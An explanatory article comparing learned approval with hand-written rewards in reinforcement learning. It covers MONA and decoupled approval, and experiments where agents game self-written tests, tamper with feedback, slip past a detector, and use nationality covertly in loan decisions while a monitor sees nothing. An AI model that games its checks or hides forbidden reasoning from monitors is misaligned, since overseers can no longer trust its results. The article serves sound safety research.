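# Learned Approval and Hand-Specified Rewards: How the Choice of Training Signal Affects Reward Hacking

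## The two kinds of training signal and what counts as hacking them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method produced programs that beat the best human Go players, and AI companies now use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

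The score used to train a program can come from a rule that people write, such as the points in a video game or a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. It can also come from a second model trained to judge the program's work roughly as a person would. Each kind of score is a stand-in for what the designers want, and under enough training a program tends to arrive at behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted. This is usually called reward hacking, and it happens with both kinds of score. How much of it happens also depends on whether the score comes before or after anyone sees the result, and on how many later rewards count towards the credit for an action. People often confuse these two decisions with the choice between a written rule and a trained judge.

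### Reinforcement learning in one small example

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the method with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the *agent*. At each step it reads the temperature, which is the *state*, and takes an *action* by turning the heater on or off. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a temperature into an action, or into odds for each action. The *reward* is 1 when the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, often with later rewards discounted.

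Suppose the room starts at 65° and the heater adds 2° per step. Readings of 65, 67, 69 and 71 earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 2. If each step of delay halves the value of a reward, the return is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The policy starts close to random. Over many episodes, training makes actions that led to high returns more likely, and the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold and not when it is warm.

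The first press of the switch earned no reward, since 67° is still too cold. Training reinforces it only because rewards from later steps count towards it. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards count in this way. In ordinary reinforcement learning (ordinary RL from here on), the horizon extends to the end of the episode. With a horizon of one step, "on" and "off" at 65° would both earn zero, and the thermostat would learn nothing at that temperature unless someone who knows that heaters gradually warm a room gave it credit for switching on. This credit is called approval, and its source is the *approver*, which can be a person, a trained model or, in some experiments, an exact mathematical function.

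The same vocabulary applies to language models, with one change. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is usually the entire reply. Lambert explains that the standard set-up for chatbots has no next state, because each episode consists of one prompt and one reply.

### Scores that people write

A *hand-specified reward* is a fixed scoring rule written by people, such as the thermostat's two-degree rule or a game score. For language models, the common forms are answer checkers and unit tests. Practitioners call training on these "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

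Lambert gives an example of each. In the first, a model must find the sum of all primes below 20 and put its final answer in a marked box. A few lines of code extract the number and compare it with 77, and the reward is 1 if they match. In the second, the model writes a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and tests check that inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. Some set-ups give a reward only when every test passes, while others give one in proportion to the number passed. A *rule-based checker* is a hand-specified reward that compares an answer or a final state with a stored correct one.

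Many tasks have no such rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the function without doing what the person wanted.

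### Scores that a model learns

Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of an agent's experience, too much for a person to watch and score directly. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did, then trained a model on those judgements and used it to score everything. This is a *learned approval model*, which scores an agent's actions or outcomes as an approver would. The judges compared two video clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had an obvious rule for scoring.

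Turning choices into scores takes a formula. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every item a score *r* and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 points gives 88%, and no gap gives 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With a 1-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B.

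This formula depends only on the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own and the model has no built-in threshold for "good enough". The model also has to allow for human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random between the two options 10% of the time, so their model never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.

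The other common method is to train a success classifier. People or an automatic check label individual samples, rather than pairs, as successes or failures, and the model learns to output the probability of success. Lambert describes the versions used for reasoning tasks, known as outcome reward models. Their labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck is labelled a success. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) combined two classifiers in a small grid world. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a known hack, and the difference was used as the reward.

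A third route is to give an existing language model written instructions on how to judge, without special training, and use its verdict as the score. This counts as learned approval in the broad sense, even though people wrote the instructions, because the verdict depends on how a trained model reads them and the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, points out that the resulting signal inherits that model's blind spots and biases. Any learned approval model that decides whether a finished answer or task is a success, whether prompted or specially trained, is a *learned judge*, the counterpart of the rule-based checker.

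### Proxy, objective and hack

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, whatever its source, and the *true objective* is what the designers want. Wang and colleagues call the difference between them the proxy gap, and they find one in training on human ratings, AI ratings and automatic checkers. In the thermostat's case, the true objective is a comfortable room, but the rule uses a sensor reading. If the agent controls a small lamp next to the sensor, it can earn full reward in a cold room by warming the sensor.

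Definitions of *reward hacking* differ, which affects which cases count. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the term when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts performance as poor only if the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead ask whether the agent got its high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood".

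Suppose a policy starts at 50 on the true objective and honest training would raise it to 90. Instead, it learns a trick that greatly increases its proxy reward, and it ends at 60. Under the test in *Correlated Proxies*, this is not hacking because the true score rose, but under the looser standard of Farquhar and colleagues, it is. The stricter test is exact but requires a measurement of the true objective, which is available only in some experiments. The looser standard defines hacking as earning a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers would not want. It requires some judgement about what they would want, but it also covers working systems, so it is better suited to a comparison that ranges from toy worlds to released products.

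Reward hacking differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent that hacks its reward may generalise perfectly, because the mistake lies in what the reward specifies.

In *over-optimisation*, the proxy reward and the true objective rise together for a while during training, then the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls. Researchers often gauge how far training has gone by the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed from its starting point. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and about 0.37 if a model that began by giving two answers equally often now gives one of them 90% of the time. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near where it began.

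The basic error a checker or judge can make is a false positive, which means accepting an output that is wrong or even empty. The *false-positive rate* is the share of such outputs that it accepts. Its effect depends on how training uses the scores. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to one question and each answer is scored relative to the group. The formula in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a score of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are wrong and the checker passes one by mistake, that answer gets the +1.7. If the checker passes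 all four, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from a written rule or a learned model, although *OR Else* (2026) cautions that how informative the comparison is depends on the size of the group and the variety of its scores.

### One step or several

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step hacking*, the agent takes one undesired action that scores well. In *multi-step hacking*, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn a high return.

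One of their test tasks allows both single-step and two-step reward hacks. A language model first writes test cases for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass them. In the single-step hack, the model writes code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. In the two-step hack, it first writes correct but very easy tests, then writes poor code that passes them. The two-step kind is usually harder to catch, because the first step can look harmless and can weaken the evaluation of the second.

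The line between single-step and multi-step reward hacking depends on what the designers call a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A two-thousand-word chatbot reply is therefore one step, and flattery within it is a single-step hack. If the designers split the same work into smaller pieces and score each one, a single-step hack may become a multi-step one.

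### Three separate choices

Anyone who sets up a training run decides at least three things about the signal.

Training signals differ in their source, timing and optimisation horizon. The source is either a written rule or a learned model. Timing separates two kinds of approval. In *foresight approval*, the approver judges an action by its predicted result, without seeing the actual one. In *outcome-based approval*, or hindsight feedback, the approver judges the action after seeing a real or simulated result.

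Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to counter multi-step hacking. It trains on a short horizon and relies on foresight approval to account for long-term consequences. The table compares it with three more familiar arrangements.

| Set-up | Source of the score | Timing | Optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game score | Written | Observed outcome: points arrive as events happen in the game | Whole episode, often with a discount |
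| Unit tests on a short program | Written | Observed outcome: the tests run the finished code | One step; many for an agent that edits and reruns code |
| Chatbot training from human ratings | Learned | Prediction: raters read the reply but do not see what comes of it | Usually one step |
| MONA | Either | Prediction | One step, or a few |

The last row is marked "Either" because approval can come from a hand-coded function as well as from a person or a model of one. Farquhar and colleagues list such a function alongside reward models, human scores and AI approvers. A learned score also doesn't imply a short horizon, since Christiano and colleagues trained their agents with standard algorithms to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time.

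Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on later outcomes. An approver can judge whether an action would help if the approver had to finish the task, or if the agent carried on. Approval depends more on outcomes when the approver simulates the rest of the episode and judges what happens there. At the extreme, the approver waits for the real result and does the same calculation as ordinary RL. The horizon is then only nominally one step, because the approval score includes the later rewards.

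Many published comparisons change two of these choices at once, and some change all three. A game-playing agent and a chatbot trained on ratings differ in source, timing and horizon, so a difference in how they hack cannot be attributed to any one of them. Heath compares ordinary RL, which uses the grid world's own reward over whole episodes, with learned approval over a one-step horizon. If learned approval leads to less hacking, the reason may be the classifiers or the short horizon.

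Some studies have cleaner designs. Christiano and colleagues compared a learned reward with the real game score under the same kind of long-horizon training, which nearly isolates the effect of the signal's source. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both groups of agents the same supervision and changed only the horizon. In another experiment, they kept the horizon short but replaced a language model's opinion of an action with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. This changes the timing of the evaluation, but it also slightly changes what produces the score.

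Comparisons of checkers with learned rewards in language models often also involve a difference that this scheme doesn't cover. Lambert reports that many teams training reasoning models with checkers dropped the KL penalty, which most training on human ratings keeps, so the two groups of models also had different limits on how far they could move from the original model.

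## What theory says each signal gives an agent reason to do

In this literature, an agent has an *incentive* to do something if doing it would raise the score that training maximises. The term describes the score and the training procedure, so an agent can have an incentive whatever it thinks, and even if training never produces the behaviour.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can safely train on an imperfect proxy, and they answer by comparing policies in pairs. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if the proxy ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. Writing J for expected return, this means that there are policies A and B with

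J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

A proxy reward is *unhackable* if training that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may give the same expected return to two policies that differ in ways that matter to the designer.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the designer's proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values the attic alone at 1 and the other two rooms at 2.

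The attic-and-bedroom proxy is safe only if the robot's choices are deterministic. Language models, like many other trained agents, pick their actions at random with learned probabilities. For example, one robot might always clean just the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, at 1 to 0.9 on average, although the owner values the second more, at 1.9 to 1.

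Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes each action in each state times the reward for doing so. Each reward's return therefore rises fastest in a fixed direction as these frequencies change. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, then from any point inside the set of possible frequencies, not on its boundary, some small change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, which makes the proxy hackable.

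The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets allow small changes to a policy in every direction. But for any finite list of policies with at least two distinct behaviours, some useful unhackable proxy exists that is not just a copy of the true ranking.

The proof uses only the numbers that a reward assigns, so it covers both hand-specified rewards and learned approval models. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before release.

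This warning is weaker than it sounds, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never come near either one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and very well on the true reward, but training is unlikely to produce it.

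*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking only for proxies that correlate with the true reward in the situations a starting policy encounters. Hacking occurs when maximising such a proxy leaves the true reward below its starting level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition. Many proxies that fail the pairwise test could pass this test.

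The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either a written rule or a learned model. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the policies available to the agent or the optimisation. Training on approval is one way to limit the optimisation.

### Approving actions instead of pursuing outcomes

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. At each decision, such an agent estimates how highly an approver would rate each available action after careful thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an ordinary chess program, which plays the move most likely to win, an approval-directed one plays the move that the approver would consider best, so it cannot win through an idea that the approver would reject.

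In exchange, mistakes in an approval signal should do less damage than mistakes in a goal. A flawed goal can reward an elaborate plan that exploits the flaw. If a tired approver rates moves superficially, the agent will play superficially, but it gets no credit for a twenty-move scheme unless the approver likes the individual moves.

This argument assumes that the ratings reach the agent intact. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) build on Christiano's idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, but assume the agent can corrupt the feedback. Suppose the approver rates an honest action at 5 and pressing a certain button at 1, but pressing the button adds 100 to the next number on the feedback channel. An agent that receives feedback on the action it has just taken gets 5 for the honest action and 101 for pressing the button. A one-step horizon doesn't remove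 the incentive to press the button, because the bonus arrives within that step.

Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy called *decoupled approval*. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the approver about the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the action it asked about. If the agent presses the button half the time, the bonus of 100 is added to half of the approver's answers, whichever action the agent asked about. Approval then averages 5 + 50 = 55 for the honest action and 1 + 50 = 51 for the button, so the honest action keeps the 4-point lead it had in the approver's own ratings. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

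The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback whatever the question. Some actions break this condition by raising the feedback only on questions about themselves. For example, a message could persuade the approver that such messages are helpful. Uesato and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings. They also assume that the approver's ratings are accurate.

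Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing a block. The approval came from a network they had trained earlier on the true rewards, which made it unusually accurate. The table gives averages over two training runs for each method.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
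|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that a rate of about 6% reflects accidental collisions with the blocks. The approval rows come from policy-gradient training, the family of methods used to train language models. With Q-learning instead, the rate was 26% for one-step approval and 12% for decoupled approval.

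The agents with one-step approval tampered when the blocks lay on their way to the apples, but did not make detours to reach the blocks. The short horizon had prevented multi-step hacking but not single-step hacking.

The detector had caught every tampering episode by an earlier agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

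### The MONA objective

Farquhar and colleagues say that decoupled approval is similar to MONA but depends on stronger assumptions. MONA changes which rewards count towards an action rather than trying to protect the feedback channel.

Write r_t for the immediate reward at step t, A_t for the foresight approval of the action at that step, and γ for the discount on later rewards. Ordinary RL reinforces an action according to the expected value of

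r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + … up to the end of the episode.

MONA uses

r_t + A_t.

Between the two lies an M-step version, which adds up the immediate rewards from a window of M steps and then adds one approval score for what lies beyond:

r_t + γ r_(t+1) + … + γ^(M−1) r_(t+M−1) + approval.

A window of one step gives MONA, and a window as long as the episode gives ordinary RL. Heavy discounting also shortens an agent's horizon, but it still gives distant rewards a small weight. The window counts nearby rewards almost fully and gives no direct weight to rewards past its end. Those later rewards still have some indirect influence when the window length M is greater than 1, because they have helped shape the policy that chooses the agent's later actions within the window.

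Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about how capable such an agent can be. If the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA learns a best possible policy. If it equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas perfect imitation could only match the expert.

Both results measure success by the proxy reward. If a hack earns the most proxy reward, approval computed from the best policy for that reward will also reward the hack. The safety benefit depends on basing approval on how the approver expects good work to proceed, which the proxy reward may not capture.

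### Which parts of the future each agent gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a *causal influence diagram*, in which points represent states, actions and rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a point if it could raise its score by setting that point directly. This incentive exists if a path of arrows leads from the action, through the point, to something that counts towards the score for that action.

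Under ordinary RL, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the last reward. All of these rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has a control incentive over those two and the state its action directly affects, but over nothing later. This is Theorem 3.1 of the paper.

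In the coding task from the previous section, writing very easy tests increases reward only because the code written in the next step will pass them. Ordinary RL counts that later reward when training the test-writing action, but MONA does not.

The agent can still influence the approval it receives. A human approver may rate an action highly because the agent has described it persuasively, and MONA reinforces persuasion like any other way of earning approval. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its action before the approver judges it, but they warn that this can make single-step hacking more likely. They advise designers to shrink each step until the approver can evaluate it accurately. A short horizon gives little protection if a single step can do serious damage.

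The theorem is about incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. An agent may set up a hack by accident because the first move happens to look good, and then need only a short horizon to finish it. Other training may also have given a language model a tendency to pursue long schemes.

A longer horizon does not always produce a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to choose the path worth 91 points, while a two-step agent follows an early reward and ends with −91.

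### A worked example: blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a grid world that Farquhar and colleagues adapted from an earlier toy problem. An agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, each step costs 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole. By pushing a box in front of the camera, the agent can keep the episode going and score twice.

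Suppose the honest plan takes 6 steps, for a return of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. In the blocking plan, suppose the agent blocks the camera in 5 steps, then gets one box into the hole at step 11 and the other at step 16, for a return of 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. An ordinary RL agent that tries both plans will learn the blocking plan, and training will reinforce every move in it, including the first push towards the camera.

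With no approval, the value of each plan from the starting position depends on how many steps of reward count:

| Steps counted | Honest plan | Blocking plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.94 | −0.06 |
| 11 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |

With these step counts, the hack becomes the better plan only when the window reaches 16 steps. A one-step learner has no reason to start blocking the camera or to head for the hole, since both first moves score −0.01.

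Approval breaks the tie in favor of the honest move. Suppose the approver predicts how the rest of the job would go if the agent did it as intended. After the first honest move, 5 steps remain, so the approval is 0.95 and the total score for the move is 0.94. If the first blocking move leaves the agent 8 steps from finishing honestly, its approval is 0.92 and its total is 0.91, which is 0.03 lower. The approver can judge this without knowing about the camera trick, because it only has to see that the push doesn't help to get one box into the hole.

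The agent in this example can still have reason to push a second box into the hole. Suppose random exploration leaves the camera blocked, one box in the hole and the other box one push away. That push earns 0.99 immediately, while any other move earns −0.01. To prevent it, the approver would have to rate some other move more than one point higher, which requires recognising that a second box is unwanted.

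### Six ways to construct approval

"Foresight approval" covers several procedures, and Farquhar and colleagues rank six of them roughly from safest to least safe. The grid world shows how each would treat the first push towards the camera.

1. The approver imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help. An approver who plans to push one box into the hole gives the blocking move a low score. The agent can learn only actions that fit into a plan the approver could carry out.
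2. The approver predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. This allows more strategies, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The approver hands the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. If traders earn money by forecasting the agent's score, they may notice that blocking the camera leads to 2 points and bid up the value of the push. The approver then passes on a high score without knowing the reason.
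4. The approver finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in the real environment, and bases the approval on the reward obtained. This rules out hacks that the approver would almost never complete. However, an approver who takes over with the camera already blocked might push in both boxes without realising that anything is wrong, so the agent gains by arranging such situations.
5. The agent finishes the task in the simulator. If it has learned the trick, it earns 1.84 there, and the blocking move gets the credit. The only hacks that this rules out are those that depend on features missing from the simulator.
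6. The approver lets the whole episode play out for real and adds up the rewards, which recreates ordinary RL.

The more a training signal depends on outcomes, the higher the measured reward generally is and the weaker the protection against reward hacking. In one experiment, basing approval on a frozen model's completion of the task brought the hacking back.

A hand-coded function that scores each move by its distance from an approved route is safer than a human who waits for the final score before giving a reward.

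### The case against short horizons

Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued against short-horizon training in 2020. One of his objections is mathematical. Take any approval function M that scores each action in each state, and define a reward

R = M(this action) − γ × M(best action at the next step).

An agent that maximises R over the whole episode prefers the same actions as a one-step agent that maximises M. Every short-horizon set-up therefore has a long-horizon equivalent with the same best policy, so the short horizon cannot be what makes the behaviour safe.

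The grid world shows that the formula is correct. With no discount, the first honest move scores 0.94 and the best move after it scores 0.95, so R is 0.94 − 0.95 = −0.01. The first blocking move scores 0.91 and the best move after it scores 0.92, so R is again −0.01. Both values match the written reward. R differs from that reward only where the approver's judgement departs from the rule, for instance if the approver gives a lower score to the push that drops in a second box. The equivalent long-horizon reward is safe because it already includes the approver's correction, which designers would not have written into a reward without the approver. Converting approval into this reward only makes the agent relearn which actions deserve credit.

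The equivalence also requires feedback that the agent cannot influence. Ngo accepted that the two kinds of training can otherwise diverge. A state where the feedback is wrongly high attracts a long-horizon agent from many steps away, but it affects a one-step agent only when the agent gets there. The tampering rates that Uesato and colleagues measured are consistent with this, although their ordinary RL and approval agents also received different kinds of feedback. Ngo doubted that this divergence would matter much in practice, since an agent is unlikely to find a way into a well-protected training system by chance.

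Ngo's objection about human approvers is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and an approver rates each paragraph by how much it will help the book sell. To judge the opening, the approver has to imagine the rest. If the agent's plan includes persuasive propaganda, an approver who imagines it in enough detail may be persuaded by it and rate the opening more highly. An approver who cannot imagine it won't be manipulated this way, but also cannot reward an opening whose value depends on such details. Ngo concluded that predictions good enough to train a highly capable agent would probably also be good enough to expose the approver to the manipulation.

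The strength of the objection varies across the six constructions. It is weak for an approver who asks only "how would I finish this?", because that judgement doesn't depend on the agent's later paragraphs. It is much stronger for an approver who simulates the agent's continuation and reads it. Safer constructions make the agent less capable, and Farquhar and colleagues leave finding the best balance in realistic settings to future work.

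Ngo also pointed out that short-horizon training need not produce short-horizon thinking. An agent that has to predict which actions an approver will consider useful in the long run may itself learn to reason about the long run. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their theorem describes what the training process rewards but does not establish what happens inside the trained model.

### Good strategies that no approver foresees

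Under MONA, the approver has the burden of predicting outcomes. When an agent emails a client, for example, the approver has to decide straight away whether the email was a good idea, whereas designers using ordinary RL can wait for the reply before rewarding or penalising the agent. A formal argument also supports judging after the outcome, at least as a defence against single-step problems such as flattery.

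The best-known example of what MONA might lose is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to train an agent to play such a move with MONA, because an approver would have marked it down.

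They reply that Go is unusual. Its rules define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins must be good. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a discovery or a hack, and the approver may be unable to tell which. MONA gives up such discoveries to avoid the hacks. That trade-off is poor for a board game, but better where the outcome measure is unreliable and an undetected failure would do serious harm.

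Monitoring is a less drastic alternative, but it can fail when the monitor's output becomes part of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, while a scanner checks its outgoing code. If ordinary RL penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the approver sees a good reason for it. Even so, in 2025 they advised developers of existing systems to improve their monitoring first, and presented MONA as preparation for more capable systems.

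### Whether MONA is just training from human ratings

For a chatbot that writes one reply at a time, the two are nearly the same, and MONA adds no protection against flattery.

Some parts of MONA also predate its name. Uesato and colleagues describe two earlier methods, TAMER and COACH, in which a person rates how desirable a robot's or program's actions are overall. Farquhar and colleagues cite research that found foresight in human feedback and trained agents to maximise that feedback one step at a time, but the research did not focus on reward hacking.

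When an agent takes several steps, training on human ratings can still use a long horizon, as the 2017 work on human comparisons did. *Process supervision*, in which an approver scores each step of a solution, can too. If a developer trains a coding agent on the sum of these scores over a whole session, an early step can earn credit by making a later step look better than it is. MONA differs by giving the early step no credit for later scores.

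## Experiments on foresight approval, and on learning that approval

Farquhar and colleagues designed three tasks in which a multi-step hack would earn more reward than honest work, and trained some agents on each task with ordinary RL and others with MONA. In the coding task, a language model writes tests and then code. In the loan task, a language model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it. The third task is the Camera Dropbox grid world.

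Both methods used the same scores and differed only in the optimisation horizon. The table shows where the scores came from in the two language-model tasks.

| | Tests and code | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the first step | A language model judges the tests; simple rules check their number and format | A language model rates how far the summary discusses nationality |
| Score for the second step | Share of the agent's own tests that its code passes, less a penalty for length | Match with a stored decision |
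| True objective | Code that passes held-out tests | Decisions that ignore nationality |
| Training runs per method | 10 | 5 |

In both tasks, the first score comes mostly from a learned judge and the second from a written rule. Every agent received both scores, so these experiments cannot show whether learned or written signals are easier to hack.

### Tests and code

The problems came from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public collection. Farquhar and colleagues removed errors and ambiguities and added new problems, which left them with 1,149, and they used 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem had 10 to 20 reference tests that the agent never saw.

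The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It already solved such problems well, so training had little left to improve. The prompt therefore told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways, so the task is less like ordinary coding than it looks.

For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then wrote code with those tests in view. A frozen copy of the same model judged the tests. A test scored 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The judge did not consider whether the ten tests covered the problem. The code's score was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score was weighted one tenth as much as the code score.

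At the start of training, the agent made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had removed many of these errors, but the two agents' tests had begun to differ. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary RL agent tested it on single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested it on sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

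By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was clearly hacking. When a problem asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The length penalty gave the wrong answer a slightly higher reward than the right one, because leaving out the call to the sorting function made the code eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

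Across the ten runs of each method, ordinary RL scored higher in training, while MONA did better on the reference tests. Both agents tried the two-step hack during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

The scoring rules explain the difference. Suppose that an agent could write ten varied tests or ten copies of an easy one, and that both sets are correct. Either set earns 0.2, which is a tenth of 1 point for quality plus 1 point for writing the right number of tests. If the code then passes eight of the varied tests or all ten of the easy ones, and the length penalty is ignored, the credit for writing the tests is:

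| Tests | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Easy | 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 | 0.2 |

MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, but this approver did not encourage thorough ones. Easy tests are also easier to get right, so any agent has a small single-step incentive to prefer them. Even the varied tests in the capitalisation example included some wrong expected outputs, which the judge would have marked down.

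### Loan decisions

The loan task simulates an agent that uses forbidden information while appearing to follow the rules. Farquhar and colleagues generated artificial applications listing income, expenses, occupation and a few other facts. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these decisions at random. After the reversals, they gave one nationality to every applicant marked "accept" and another to everyone marked "reject". Income and expenses therefore predicted the final decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it.

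The agent first wrote a summary of the relevant factors. A frozen language model penalized the summary by up to 1 point for discussing nationality. The agent then made a decision from the summary alone, earning +1 if it matched the stored decision and −1 if it did not. Without information about nationality, the agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but with the nationality it could reach 1.

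MONA agents scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality. Ordinary RL agents scored higher, so their decisions must have depended on information about nationality. The monitor found almost nothing for either type of agent, with average penalties below 0.002.

To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the stored decision. An agent that relied entirely on nationality would drop from +1 to −1 on this test. The ordinary RL agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

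In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned a bonus for discussing nationality. The ordinary RL agent still used nationality without openly mentioning it. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, which shaped what it tried. If so, the approval did very little in this task, and the benefit of MONA came from giving the summary no credit for the decision that followed.

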